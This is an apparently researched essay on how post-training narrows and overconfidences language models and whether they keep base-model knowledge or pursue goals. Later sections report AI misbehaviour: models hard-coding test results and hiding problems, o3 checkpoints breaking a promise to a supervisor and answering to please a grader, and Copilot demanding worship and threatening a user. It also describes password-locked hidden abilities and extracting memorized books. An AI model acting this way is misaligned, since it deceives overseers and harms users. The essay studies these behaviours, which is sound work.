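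Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, so part of this preference may be for better writing. Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to log probabilities per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If the per-token values are averages, then for answers of 100 tokens the α in the formula is only about 0.006, and at β = 0.1 the power is 1.06 rather than 6.7. The data support a preference for typical text but not the amount of collapse that one might infer from the formula.

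The bias also can't be the whole cause. In Zhang and colleagues' test on poems, the diversity score of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before any preference training.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, doesn't depend on the theory being right. The user prompts the model to sample five responses at random from the full distribution and give each a numeric probability. In another version, the responses should come from the tails, each with a probability below 0.10. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when it is asked for a distribution, its most typical reply resembles the distribution learned in pretraining.

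In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests. On the poems, the DPO version of Tülu 3 kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with the method and 23.8% without it. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. For example, three direct requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" all produced stories in which Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold. Verbalized Sampling produced stories about an email from a friend, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses during a set.

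But much of the gain from Verbalized Sampling may come from asking for several answers at once, since the model can avoid repeating what it has already written. Zhang and colleagues had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). Jokes averaged 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. Asking for probabilities seemed to matter more for poems, which averaged 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested the method on simple questions with many answers and found it no better overall than asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with stated probabilities, while Llama 8B's was 92.4% and 93.8%.

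A list can also be varied without having the right frequencies. When West and Potts had tuned models list ten random numbers, the models mostly avoided repeats, though fair draws would contain several. Zhang and colleagues found better evidence by asking Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states. Averaged over ten trials, its stated probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from how often each name appears in RedPajama, a large public collection of pretraining text. When asked directly for a state, the model kept naming California and Texas.

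They also had models play people being urged to donate to a charity. With Verbalized Sampling, the donations were distributed more like those of real participants, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small Llama model trained on such conversations.

Without such prompts, the collapse can still be extreme. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), for example, requests for a random butterfly almost always got the answer "Monarch", and requests for a random Disney film almost always got "The Lion King".

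### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared models' descriptions of a distribution with their samples from it. They first told a model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The model's probability for the token "H" was often far from the stated probability. Yet the same model could state the odds well and could write a sequence of 30 flips with about the right share of heads.

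They then asked models to answer survey questions as members of a group, such as Democrats or the people of some country. They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For example, the distance between 70/30 and 90/10 is 0.2. GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated the percentages, 0.278 when it wrote 30 sample answers in a row, and 0.550 when they used its token probabilities. Spreading the probability evenly over the options would have given an error of 0.363, lower than that of the token probabilities.

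With only 30 samples, even perfect random draws would have had an error of 0.115, which accounts for part of the gap between stating a distribution and sampling from it. Some prompts also included the group's real answers to five similar questions, so not all of the knowledge came from the model. After temperature scaling, GPT-4's token probabilities had an error of only 0.273, which suggests they still contained much of the right information.

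The probabilities a tuned model gives to answers can differ greatly from the percentages it states, as in this example with invented numbers. In a survey, 60% of people answer "yes", 30% "no" and 10% "unsure". When a tuned model has to answer as a random participant, it gives "yes" a probability of 99%, "unsure" 0.8% and "no" 0.2%. When asked for the percentages instead, it states 55% "yes", 33% "no" and 12% "unsure".

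The samples have a total variation error of 0.39, compared with 0.05 for the stated distribution. When used to predict real participants' answers, the samples have an average loss of 2.35, while the stated distribution has a loss of 0.90, which is about the lowest possible. Changing the temperature would not fix the samples, because "unsure" would remain more likely than "no". But a short program could sample from the stated distribution by drawing a number from 1 to 100 and returning "yes" up to 55, "no" from 56 to 88 and "unsure" above 88. The program and the model together would produce well-distributed answers, even though 99 out of 100 of the model's own answers are the same.

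This method needs a list of possible answers short enough to write down. It works for survey options and US states, but nobody can list all possible stories with their probabilities. Verbalized Sampling instead asks the model for five at a time, so the stated probabilities don't cover most of the stories it might have written.

### Knowledge about frequencies

An accurate stated distribution shows that the model has learned something about frequencies, but not that tuning preserved the base model's predictive distribution. Pretraining text contains opinion polls, population tables and articles about popular names. A model can learn from these that 60% of some group supports a policy, as it learns any other fact, and reproduce the figure when prompted. A base model's predictive distribution also covers frequencies that nobody has ever counted, such as how often a comma follows a certain phrase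 on a certain forum.

The result for US states fits both explanations. Claude might have kept the distribution from pretraining, or it might have made up sensible percentages based on which states are large and famous. The comparison also used counts from a public corpus rather than the probabilities of Claude's own base model. How often a state's name appears in text may differ from how often people give it when asked to name a state.

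The two explanations lead to different predictions where the base model's probabilities are unusual. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original davinci gave 42 a slightly higher probability than other numbers. A tuned model that relies on a description would assign every number the same probability, or perhaps assign more to 7 and 42 because people like them. One that still has access to its base model's predictions should reproduce that model's pattern, including peaks that no article mentions. To test this, researchers would need the base and tuned versions of an open model, and many contexts without published statistics. They could then check whether the tuned model's stated probabilities are closer to its own base model's than to those of other base models that predict the same text equally well.

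## Is the base model's distribution still in the weights?

Changing the temperature or asking a model to state a distribution leaves its weights unchanged, so these methods find only what the tuned model can still express. Brief retraining can uncover more. If it restores something that disappeared in post-training, the weights may have stored it all along, or the model may have learned it again during retraining.

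### Uncovering or teaching anew

A model's behaviour before retraining can't settle whether the base model's distribution is still in the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical from outside, and that both can improve with more training data. The training method doesn't settle the question either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that SFT and reinforcement learning can each uncover behaviour or teach it.

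Researchers can instead compare how much information the new data supply with how much of the lost behavior returns. *Excess Description Length* measures the information supplied as the model's total loss on the training examples, each scored just before the model learns from it, minus the finished model's total loss on the same examples. For example, two models might train on 1,000 two-option questions, both starting at 50/50, which is a loss of 1 bit per question. One assigns 99% probability to every right answer after ten examples, while the other needs 500. By this measure, the first absorbed about 10 bits and the second about 493. Restoring the right answers to hundreds of unrelated questions with only 10 bits suggests that the model already had most of the information it needed, but it isn't proof, because a simple rule also takes few bits to learn.

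Testing material that is absent from the retraining data also helps. If a model is retrained on one poem and then recites a different one, it can't have learned the second poem from the retraining.

The most demanding control is to run the same training on a model that was never trained on the material. That model should otherwise have the same history, because a network with random parameters would have to learn English as well. Suppose two models have the same pretraining data, except that only the first model's data includes the posts of a small forum. Both go through the same post-training and then train briefly on some of the forum's posts. If perplexity on the forum's other posts falls from 20 to 13 in the first model and from 21 to 18 in the second, the second model's drop shows how much retraining teaches without earlier exposure to the forum. The first model's extra four points come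 from what survived post-training.

*Less Loss, Fixed Weights* (2026) uses a related control when measuring how much a fixed adjustment to a tuned model's outputs can restore its lost ability to predict web text. Fitting an adjustment to a particular text will improve any model's predictions of that text, so the study fits the same kind of adjustment to the base model and counts only the extra improvement in the tuned model.

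*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) used models known to have a hidden ability, because they had been trained to show it only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations without the password brought performance close to the unlocked level on every task except writing critiques of code. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model, though still below the unlocked level, so they are unlikely to have learned the extra skill from the demonstrations.

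Hidden abilities can therefore come back with little training. But the researchers designed these password locks to keep the ability intact, which ordinary post-training does not aim to do. We need separate evidence to tell whether ordinary post-training hides the base model's distribution or erases it.

### Long passages from books

The strongest evidence of hidden material concerns memorized text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of passages from 81 copyrighted books and measured how much of each book the models reproduced. They counted a word as reproduced if it was part of a matching run of at least five words in any of 100 samples per passage. The ordinary tuned GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.4% of each book's words, and no matching run exceeded 26 words.

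They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a writing exercise based on other books. Models trained only on Haruki Murakami's novels had an average coverage of 48.5% on books by 32 other authors, and some runs exceeded 460 words.

The average overstates how much the models recited. About three quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, which can match by chance. When Liu and colleagues scored the fine-tuned models' output against unrelated books, coverage still averaged 11.1%. Runs of more than 50 words made up only 5.6% of the covered words, or a little under 3% of the average book. But the amount varied widely, and GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs that long.

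The long runs easily pass the information test. Even a model that gave every correct next word a probability of 50% would produce 460 of them in a row with a probability below 10^−138. Neither Murakami's novels nor the descriptions supply the other authors' sentences. A description's overlap with its passage had almost no correlation with the longest match (between −0.09 and 0.09, depending on the measure of overlap).

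The training text mattered, though. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels brought back about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as training on Murakami's did, but machine-written stories brought back almost no long runs, so the exercise alone does not seem to be enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training reactivates stored text instead of teaching new text. They didn't test a model that had never been trained on the books, but it is hard to see where else passages of hundreds of words could have come from.

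Llama 3.1 405B allows a more direct comparison, because Meta released both the base and tuned versions. The base model's coverage reached 92%. On the books tested, the tuned version's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and training on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. This training, which was entirely in English, also recovered passages from two French novels. Post-training had therefore hidden much more text than it erased. The passages that weren't recovered may have been erased, or may be recoverable with a better method.

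This result is evidence that tuning did not erase memorized books, but such books are an unusual part of the base distribution. A memorized passage has essentially one continuation, with a probability near 100%. Recovering it shows that the weights kept some very sharp peaks, but doesn't show that they kept the 70/30 splits between continuations that disappear in mode collapse. Recovery was also more complete for popular books than for obscure ones (the correlation between coverage and the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70), so tuning might more easily erase patterns the base model rarely saw, such as the habits of a small forum.

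### Web text from a reasoning model

In a broader attempt at recovery, Jack Morris tried to turn gpt-oss-20b back into a base model. OpenAI had released this open reasoning model in August 2025 without its base version. According to VentureBeat (2025), prompts didn't work, so Morris trained an adjustment equal in size to 0.3% of the model's parameters on ordinary web documents. The adjusted model wrote natural-looking web text and no longer reasoned before answering. It also reproduced three of the six book excerpts that Morris tried.

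Morris says the model has the base model's distribution "with some error", but does not claim to have recovered the original weights. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that error without the base model.

The new data amounted to less than one ten-thousandth of a web corpus used to train Olmo 2. That is too little text to teach a model English, history and programming, but gpt-oss-20b hadn't lost those. Its writing style changed most visibly, and a small sample can teach style. A small SFT set taught InstructGPT to answer like an assistant, and a small set of web pages could similarly teach a model to write like web text instead, without uncovering the base model's distribution.

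Retraining on web pages also moves the model towards the frequencies of text in those pages, whatever the original base model would have predicted. Critics suspected that OpenAI had trained gpt-oss heavily on synthetic text. If so, the base model's distribution may have differed a good deal from that of ordinary web pages, and some of the change from retraining may have moved the model away from the base model's distribution.

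The book excerpts are better evidence of recovery, because a small sample of web pages is unlikely to contain them, but there were only six. Traces of post-training also remained. The model sometimes acted like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, but a base model that has read chat transcripts may do the same. It could also still reason inside the original chat template, though less well.

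Natural-looking text is a weak test of a distribution, because a model can write convincing web pages while its probabilities are still off. The tuned Llama 2 models discussed earlier still lagged behind their base models after further next-token training. Morris planned to extend the work to models such as Qwen, whose base versions are public. Researchers could then compare the retrained model's probabilities directly with the base model's, on kinds of text missing from the retraining data.

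### Training a model towards one side

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, caused the damage themselves, which let them measure the same abilities before it, after it and after a repair. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite sides of one of six cultural dimensions, such as collectivism versus individualism. Another dimension is comfort with uncertainty, as in the choice between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open.

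For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model to choose one side and another copy to choose the other, which gave twelve runs per model. They did this by SFT with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They kept all questions about work and family out of the training, along with a third of the questions on each other topic, and tested the models on these. Every test question came in three forms:

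- **Default:** the prompt names no side, and the score is how often the model chooses the trained side.
- **Following:** the prompt describes one side and tells the model to answer accordingly.
- **Recognition:** the prompt describes one side and asks which of the two actions expresses it.

For following and recognition, a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right for both sides. Independent coin flips would therefore score 25%, and a model that always chooses the same action would score zero. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1.

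| | Chooses the trained side by default | Follows both sides | Recognizes both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After one-sided training | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After the repair | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default starts at 50% because the runs cover both sides of every dimension. One-sided training made the model choose the trained side on almost every question, as intended, but it also stopped the model from choosing the other side when asked.

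Preference training had similar effects. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, following and recognition fell below 25% when β was 0.05 but stayed above 80% when β was 2. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Both abilities also declined during RLHF on Llama 3.1. Dierking and colleagues then reversed a quarter of the preferences used to build the reward model. At a β of 0.001, the model still defaulted to the trained side 93% of the time, compared with 92% when the preferences were unanimous. When the preferences were split 55/45, the rate was 70%.

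These experiments show what a one-sided signal can do to the model it is applied to. They don't show what a company's full post-training does to a base model, because GPT-4.1 mini was already tuned and real post-training combines many aims instead of pushing one side of one value.

### Did the other side disappear?

A model could fail to follow an instruction because it can't identify which action fits, or because it can but chooses the other action anyway. Dierking and colleagues found that on most questions where models failed to follow the instruction, they also failed to identify the fitting action, so knowingly choosing the wrong action explains only a small part of the loss.

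The model failed the recognition tests, but its weights still contained the distinction between the two sides. By default, it chose the trained side on 99% of the questions about work and family, topics it had never seen in this training. It had to tell the two actions apart to do this, and with only two options, finding the individualist action also identifies the collectivist one. Its score for following the instructions was 0.9%, far below the 25% that coin flips would give, so it was not guessing. It gave the trained answer under both instructions because the description in the prompt no longer controlled the answer.

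Free-form answers support the same conclusion. A language model rated Llama's answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 fully expresses the side the prompt asked for. When told to take the side that training opposed, Llama scored 6.28 before training and 5.12 afterwards. After training, it could still argue for that side in its own words, even though it almost never chose that side's action from a list.

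To repair the collapsed Llama models, Dierking and colleagues trained them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. None of these prompts asked the model to adopt a view. A small number of updates raised both recognition and instruction following on the test questions from near zero to over 90%. The default set by the one-sided training stayed at 92% or more in ten of the twelve runs but fell to 74% and 35% in the other two. Free-form answers also followed instructions again, scoring 6.63, slightly above the original 6.28.

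Dierking and colleagues caution that the prompts for recognition and following have similar wording and differ only in the task. Some of the improvement in following may come from practice on a closely related task, so the experiment doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of following.

### How much of the repair was relearning?

The repair used between 219 and 254 questions per dimension. For each question, the model needed to learn at most which of two actions belonged to which side, which is about one bit. That is little information, but the collapsed model could already sort the actions, so it needed only a rule such as "choose the action that fits the description". A few examples could teach that rule to a model that had never followed it.

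Clearer evidence comes from work and family, topics that Dierking and colleagues left out of the repair questions. After the repair, recognition was 93% for work and 92% for family, and following was 94% and 93%. Since the repair didn't cover these topics, the model must have relied on what it already knew about collectivism at work or individualism in a family. This shows that the knowledge survived, but not whether the habit of using it on request did.

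Dierking and colleagues didn't give the same recognition training to a model without the ability, but a second experiment comes close. They used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans in the US mostly disagree. Before any training, the model recognized both groups' positions on only 13% of the test questions and followed both on 46%. After one-sided training and the repair, it recognized both on 64% and followed both on 66%.

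The repaired model therefore did better than it had before the damage. On the cultural questions too, recognition ended at 94%, compared with 76% originally. Some of the missing ability may have been hidden from the start, since a language model was surely trained on text about what Democrats and Republicans think. But a rise after retraining isn't enough to show that a lost ability has returned. A fairer comparison would also train the undamaged model on the recognition questions and count how many updates each version needs.

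The repair restored the models' ability to express either side, but not their original distribution. With a neutral prompt, the repaired models still choose the trained side 90% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for the original model. The scores don't measure another difference, because they compare only the probabilities of the two answer letters. The original model gave these letters 91% to 95% of the next-token probability, but seven of the twelve repaired models gave them less than 20%. In the five that gave them at least half, following still averaged 95%.

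### Repairs that use the base model

Other methods restore calibration very well but don't show that a tuned model kept anything, because they take the missing information from the base model. One is model merging, which combines the weights of two models. In its simplest form, each parameter becomes

(1 − λ) × base value + λ × tuned value

so λ = 0 gives the base model and λ = 1 the tuned one. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried this and more elaborate versions on three model families. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.198. A merge at λ = 0.9 reduced this to 0.074, and its accuracy was 51.0%, slightly higher than either parent's.

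The step from the tuned model to good calibration is small, but it moves billions of parameters at once in exactly the right direction, and nobody could have found that direction from the tuned model alone. As Hu and colleagues note, merging reintroduces the base model's weights. At λ = 0, it recovers the base distribution perfectly whatever post-training has destroyed, so this recovery doesn't show that the tuned weights still contained that distribution.

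A merged model can also improve on the tuned model without resembling the base model. On SimBench, which tests how well models predict the distribution of people's responses, the best merge scored 20.4, the tuned model 18.2 and the base model 7.7. Merging is useful to developers who have both sets of weights, but a gain from it doesn't show whether the tuned model had kept the knowledge or the base model's weights restored it.

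Calibration against the base model has a milder form of the same problem. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a base model's behaviour on questions without answer keys to choose a temperature for its tuned version. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.108 to 0.029 for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.167 to 0.024 for the tuned Qwen2.5-14B.

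The correction uses only one number from the base model, so most of what it needs is in the tuned model's own probabilities, as the earlier temperature results also suggest. But finding that number requires the base model. And if someone chooses a temperature to make two models agree, their agreement is not evidence that the tuned model kept the base distribution.

### Facts inside the tuned model

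Researchers can also look for surviving knowledge without retraining the model, by applying a probe to its internal states. A probe can learn things from its own training data, so a version of the relearning objection still applies. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by fitting a probe to a base model and applying it unchanged to the tuned version.

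Researchers gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, such as ones placing a city in the right or wrong country. Subtracting a model's average internal state for false statements from its average for true ones gives a direction that separates the two. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the tuned model's states with 81% to 99% accuracy. The accuracy of a direction fitted to the tuned model itself differed by less than four percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model's states also changed its answers between "true" and "false" about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction.

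The same method showed a large change in refusals. Adding its own refusal direction made the tuned model refuse every harmless request in a test, while adding the base model's made it refuse only 8%. Because the method can detect changes from post-training, its result about true and false statements is more convincing.

Du and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one internal state with the state from a matching true statement, and measured how far the answer moved towards "true". The resulting maps for the base and tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher, though the maps round weaker effects down to zero and so could miss subtle changes. In a further test, states from the base model nearly always worked inside the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed inside the base model. Post-training seems to have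 kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens, in base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training barely changed the heads that retrieve an answer. But the ten strongest early heads that carry an opinion stated in the prompt had more than twice the effect in the tuned model (0.116, against 0.051 in the base). The tuned model can therefore retrieve the same answer as before and still agree with a user who is wrong. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six open base models with their tuned versions, also locates the change in how models read out what they represent.

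These studies support the hidden-knowledge reading for facts, but not necessarily for probabilities over text. A tuned model could still know exactly which cities are in France but lose the base model's probabilities for how a stranger would continue a sentence about Paris.

### Uncertainty inside the tuned model

There is less evidence about uncertainty. Luo and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They applied the network's final output step to the internal state at every layer to track the probabilities of answers A, B, C and D. When the two models chose the same answer, their probabilities stayed close through most of the network, but the tuned model ended up more confident. When they chose different answers, their probabilities were close in the early layers and then diverged sharply at an intermediate layer.

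The questions that both models answer the same way fit the hidden-knowledge reading, because the tuned model seems to reach its answer much as the base model does and then become overconfident. Rescaling can correct this overconfidence, but it can't undo a change of answer that begins halfway through the network. Agreement between the models in early layers is weak evidence in both cases, since early states may contain little information about the answer in either model.

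If post-training mainly inflated confidence, it might have done so through a mechanism that works like a temperature setting. Networks contain a few "entropy neurons" that can make the output distribution sharper or flatter with little effect on the order of the tokens. Du and colleagues found mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, in base and tuned models, and concluded that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons respond to a given text, so they could still contribute to overconfidence by responding differently after post-training.

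## Do collapse and overconfidence show that a model pursues goals instead of predicting?

A tuned model may keep much of what its base model knew and still be a different kind of system, one that picks its words for what they will bring about. Collapse and overconfidence can seem to support this, by an argument in four steps:

1. A faithful predictor of text would be as varied as the text and only as confident as it is accurate.
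2. Tuned models are less varied than text and more confident than they are accurate.
3. So tuned models are no longer faithful predictors of text.
4. So they choose their outputs for the consequences, which is to say that they pursue goals.

Here, "choosing an output for its consequences" means that the output would change if only the model's information about those consequences changed, which we can test.

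### What the loss of spread establishes

How varied a faithful predictor's output should be depends on the context. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes giving 143 words of an article by the journalist Timothy B. Lee to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model named Lee as the author, although it was older than the article. Suppose ten writers are equally common in the training text, and each always opens letters with a different greeting. A faithful predictor should give each greeting a probability of 10% until the context reveals the writer, and then give that writer's greeting 100%. Anyone who sampled the predictor only after that point would think it had collapsed.

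There is still good evidence that tuned models match ordinary text less well than their base models. They are overconfident on plain exam text and have higher perplexity on people's Reddit comments, where the context doesn't call for a single answer. So the argument is sound up to its third step, as long as "text" there means web text.

But a model can stop predicting web text and still predict something else. A weather forecaster trained only on records from Cairo would still be a forecaster, even though it would give almost the same forecast every day and be badly overconfident in London. A model can also fail to predict without pursuing a goal. Adding random noise to a network's weights makes its predictions worse without giving it a goal, and SFT, which never scores the consequences of a model's own outputs, can cause collapse by itself. The last step therefore needs evidence that the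 outputs depend on their consequences, which the first three steps don't provide.

Varied outputs and good calibration don't rule out goals either. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on using predictors safely, warns that a supposed predictor could be a deceptive agent. If people checked for agents by measuring entropy, such an agent would have a reason to keep its outputs varied.

### A predictor of highly rated text

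*Conditioning Predictive Models* also raises the question of whether a model trained with RLHF is a predictor conditioned on rewarded text. For a model at the exact optimum of the RLHF objective, the answer is always yes in a formal sense, provided that rewards have an upper limit. Imagine a judge who accepts each text x with probability

e^((r(x) − highest reward)/β)

This number is always between 0 and 1, and the base model's distribution over accepted texts is exactly the RLHF optimum. In the earlier example, the base model assigns 60% probability to answer A and 40% to answer B, and B earns 0.1 more reward. At β = 0.1, the judge accepts every B and 37% of the A's, so B makes up 64% of the accepted answers. At β = 0.01, the judge accepts only one A in 22,000, so a model that predicted accepted answers perfectly would almost always write B.

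But this judge is hypothetical, and its strictness comes from β, not from the raters. Suppose a real rater approves 52.5% of B answers and 47.5% of A answers, the same slight preference that a reward difference of 0.1 represents. A model that predicts approved answers would give B a probability of 42%. The collapsed model fits this description only if we condition on approval by someone far more selective than the actual raters. Like the reweighting formula it comes from, the conditioning reading can therefore fit nearly any model if the reward is chosen afterwards.

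Developers could also condition a model directly by writing each answer's rating in front of it, training the model to predict the resulting text, and then starting every prompt with a top rating. The loss would be a proper scoring rule, so the model should learn the real variety of top-rated answers. Reward maximization with a weak KL penalty instead removes any variation that affects the reward. If this contrast held in practice, we could at least infer from collapse which kind of training a model had gone through.

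The collapse of text-davinci-002 makes it doubtful that collapse shows a model is pursuing goals. OpenAI trained it to imitate answers with top marks, which is close to conditioning on a high rating, and it still collapsed. One possible explanation is that repeated selection has the same effect as reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time, and raters give top marks to 30% of A answers and 33% of B answers. Retraining on only the top-marked answers raises B to 42%. After 50 rounds, each sampling from the newest model, the odds of B have risen by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, and B reaches 98.7%, even though the model trained in each round accurately predicts that round's data. Overfitting to a small set of answers could also have narrowed text-davinci-002.

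A tuned model could be unsafe even if it is just a conditioned predictor. Asking a predictor for better results means conditioning on something less likely, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that this raises the risk that the predicted text is harmful.

### A predictor of one character

We could also still describe a tuned model as a predictor by saying that post-training changes whose words it predicts. According to Understanding AI, a base model has no default personality and learns to imitate the author of whatever text it gets, whereas chatbot training teaches it to play one character all the time. A tuned model's answers would then be similar because one character gives them all, much as a known letter writer always uses the same greeting.

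This view can also explain overconfidence. If the character always answers quiz questions firmly, a 99% probability for its answer may be well calibrated as a prediction of what the character would say, even if the answer is right only 80% of the time. But there is no independent record of what the Assistant "would have said", so this explanation is hard to test with calibration data alone.

Research on models' internal states gives this view some support. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant persona to a single direction in a model's internal states. The direction seems to encode traits of the Assistant and of the stock characters it draws on. Deliberate prompts can push a model away from the Assistant end, and some ordinary conversations make it drift. In an extreme case in February 2024, a Reddit user told Microsoft's Copilot that they didn't like its new name, SupremacyAGI.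 Copilot took on the name, demanded worship, and threatened another user with torture.

How a few sentences can produce such a change is easier to explain if the model can still play many characters. The direction is weaker evidence, because an agent with a habitual manner might also have an internal state that tracks how far it has departed from it.

### The case for an agent

*Compendium of problems with RLHF* takes the opposite view, that RLHF trains a model to steer text toward whatever earns reward. It cites the model whose stories could suddenly turn into a wedding party as weak evidence that a model does whatever scores well in training.

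This view is right about the training pressure, since under RLHF an early word can gain probability because of what it led to. But a model can respond to this pressure without representing the reward. *Physics of RL* points out that, in the limiting case, a model could memorize a table of good actions for every training situation. The wedding parties might be a habit of this kind, which training strengthened because it had led to high reward.

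We can also assign a goal to any model after the fact. Any distribution p is the one that maximizes average reward plus entropy if we define the reward of a text x as log p(x). By this standard, a base model pursues the goal of writing typical web pages, and even a random number generator has a goal. Saying that a model has a goal is informative only if we name the goal first and can use it to predict what the model will do in new circumstances.

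Cheating is better evidence than repetition that a model pursues goals. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that current systems routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on the test set or play down problems in their work. These actions have little in common except that each raises a score. Redwood Research calls the behaviour "somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly looks like a general motivation to do well in training and evaluations.

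### Three systems that all say Paris

Suppose that when people name a city, 40% say Paris, 35% London and 25% Rome, and that a tuned model says Paris 99% of the time. The model could be predicting one author who loves Paris. It could be equivalent to a base model run at a temperature of 0.03, which raises Paris from 40% to 99%. Or it could be seeking the approval of a grader who likes Paris. The samples, entropy and calibration error would be the same in all three cases. If all three systems are equally likely to give narrow output, observing it doesn't change their relative odds.

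A goal-seeker might not even be narrow, since winning at hide and seek takes unpredictability and planning takes consistency only within an answer.

The three models would respond differently to changes in circumstances. In a context where most writers say London, the low-temperature model would switch to London and the other two would stay with Paris. If the models learned that the grader now prefers London, only the approval-seeker would switch.

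### Changing what the grader seems to want

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this second kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model during training, a scoring program during a test or a monitor during deployment.

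The researchers generated thousands of articles, memos and textbooks that presented invented preferences as fact, and fine-tuned the model on them with ordinary next-token training. They didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognize a test. One model did recognize a test and submitted the code it thought the testers wanted to see. The documents described only what the grader and other parties wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

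If a model learns only that its grader likes a certain coding style, it may conclude that users like it too, and adopt the style for their sake. To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues set the parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted lists built in a single line of Python, known as a comprehension, and that users wanted loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

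grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the direction the grader prefers. A model that has collapsed onto comprehensions, and whose output doesn't depend on the grader, would use them 99% of the time in both copies, for a gap of zero. A varied model with rates of 60% and 40% would have a gap of 20 points. The gap can therefore detect an effect of the grader that entropy can't.

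To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party (the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On a set of short Python tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. In gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the gap changed far less in a second cheating model, based on Kimi K2.5. This matched its makers' impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

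The main results come from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 during a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other parties, such as users and a fictional EU law, stayed fairly flat. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, not to instructions in general.

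In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early checkpoint and by about 68 in the late one. Narrowing alone is hard to square with this change, because a late model that had merely settled on one habit would have broken its promise at similar rates whatever the grader supposedly preferred.

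In one transcript, a late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. It answered 4. A model with ordinary collapse might always answer 97, which is odd but not random, whereas this checkpoint ignored the request in favour of the score. Højmark and colleagues picked this transcript by hand, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

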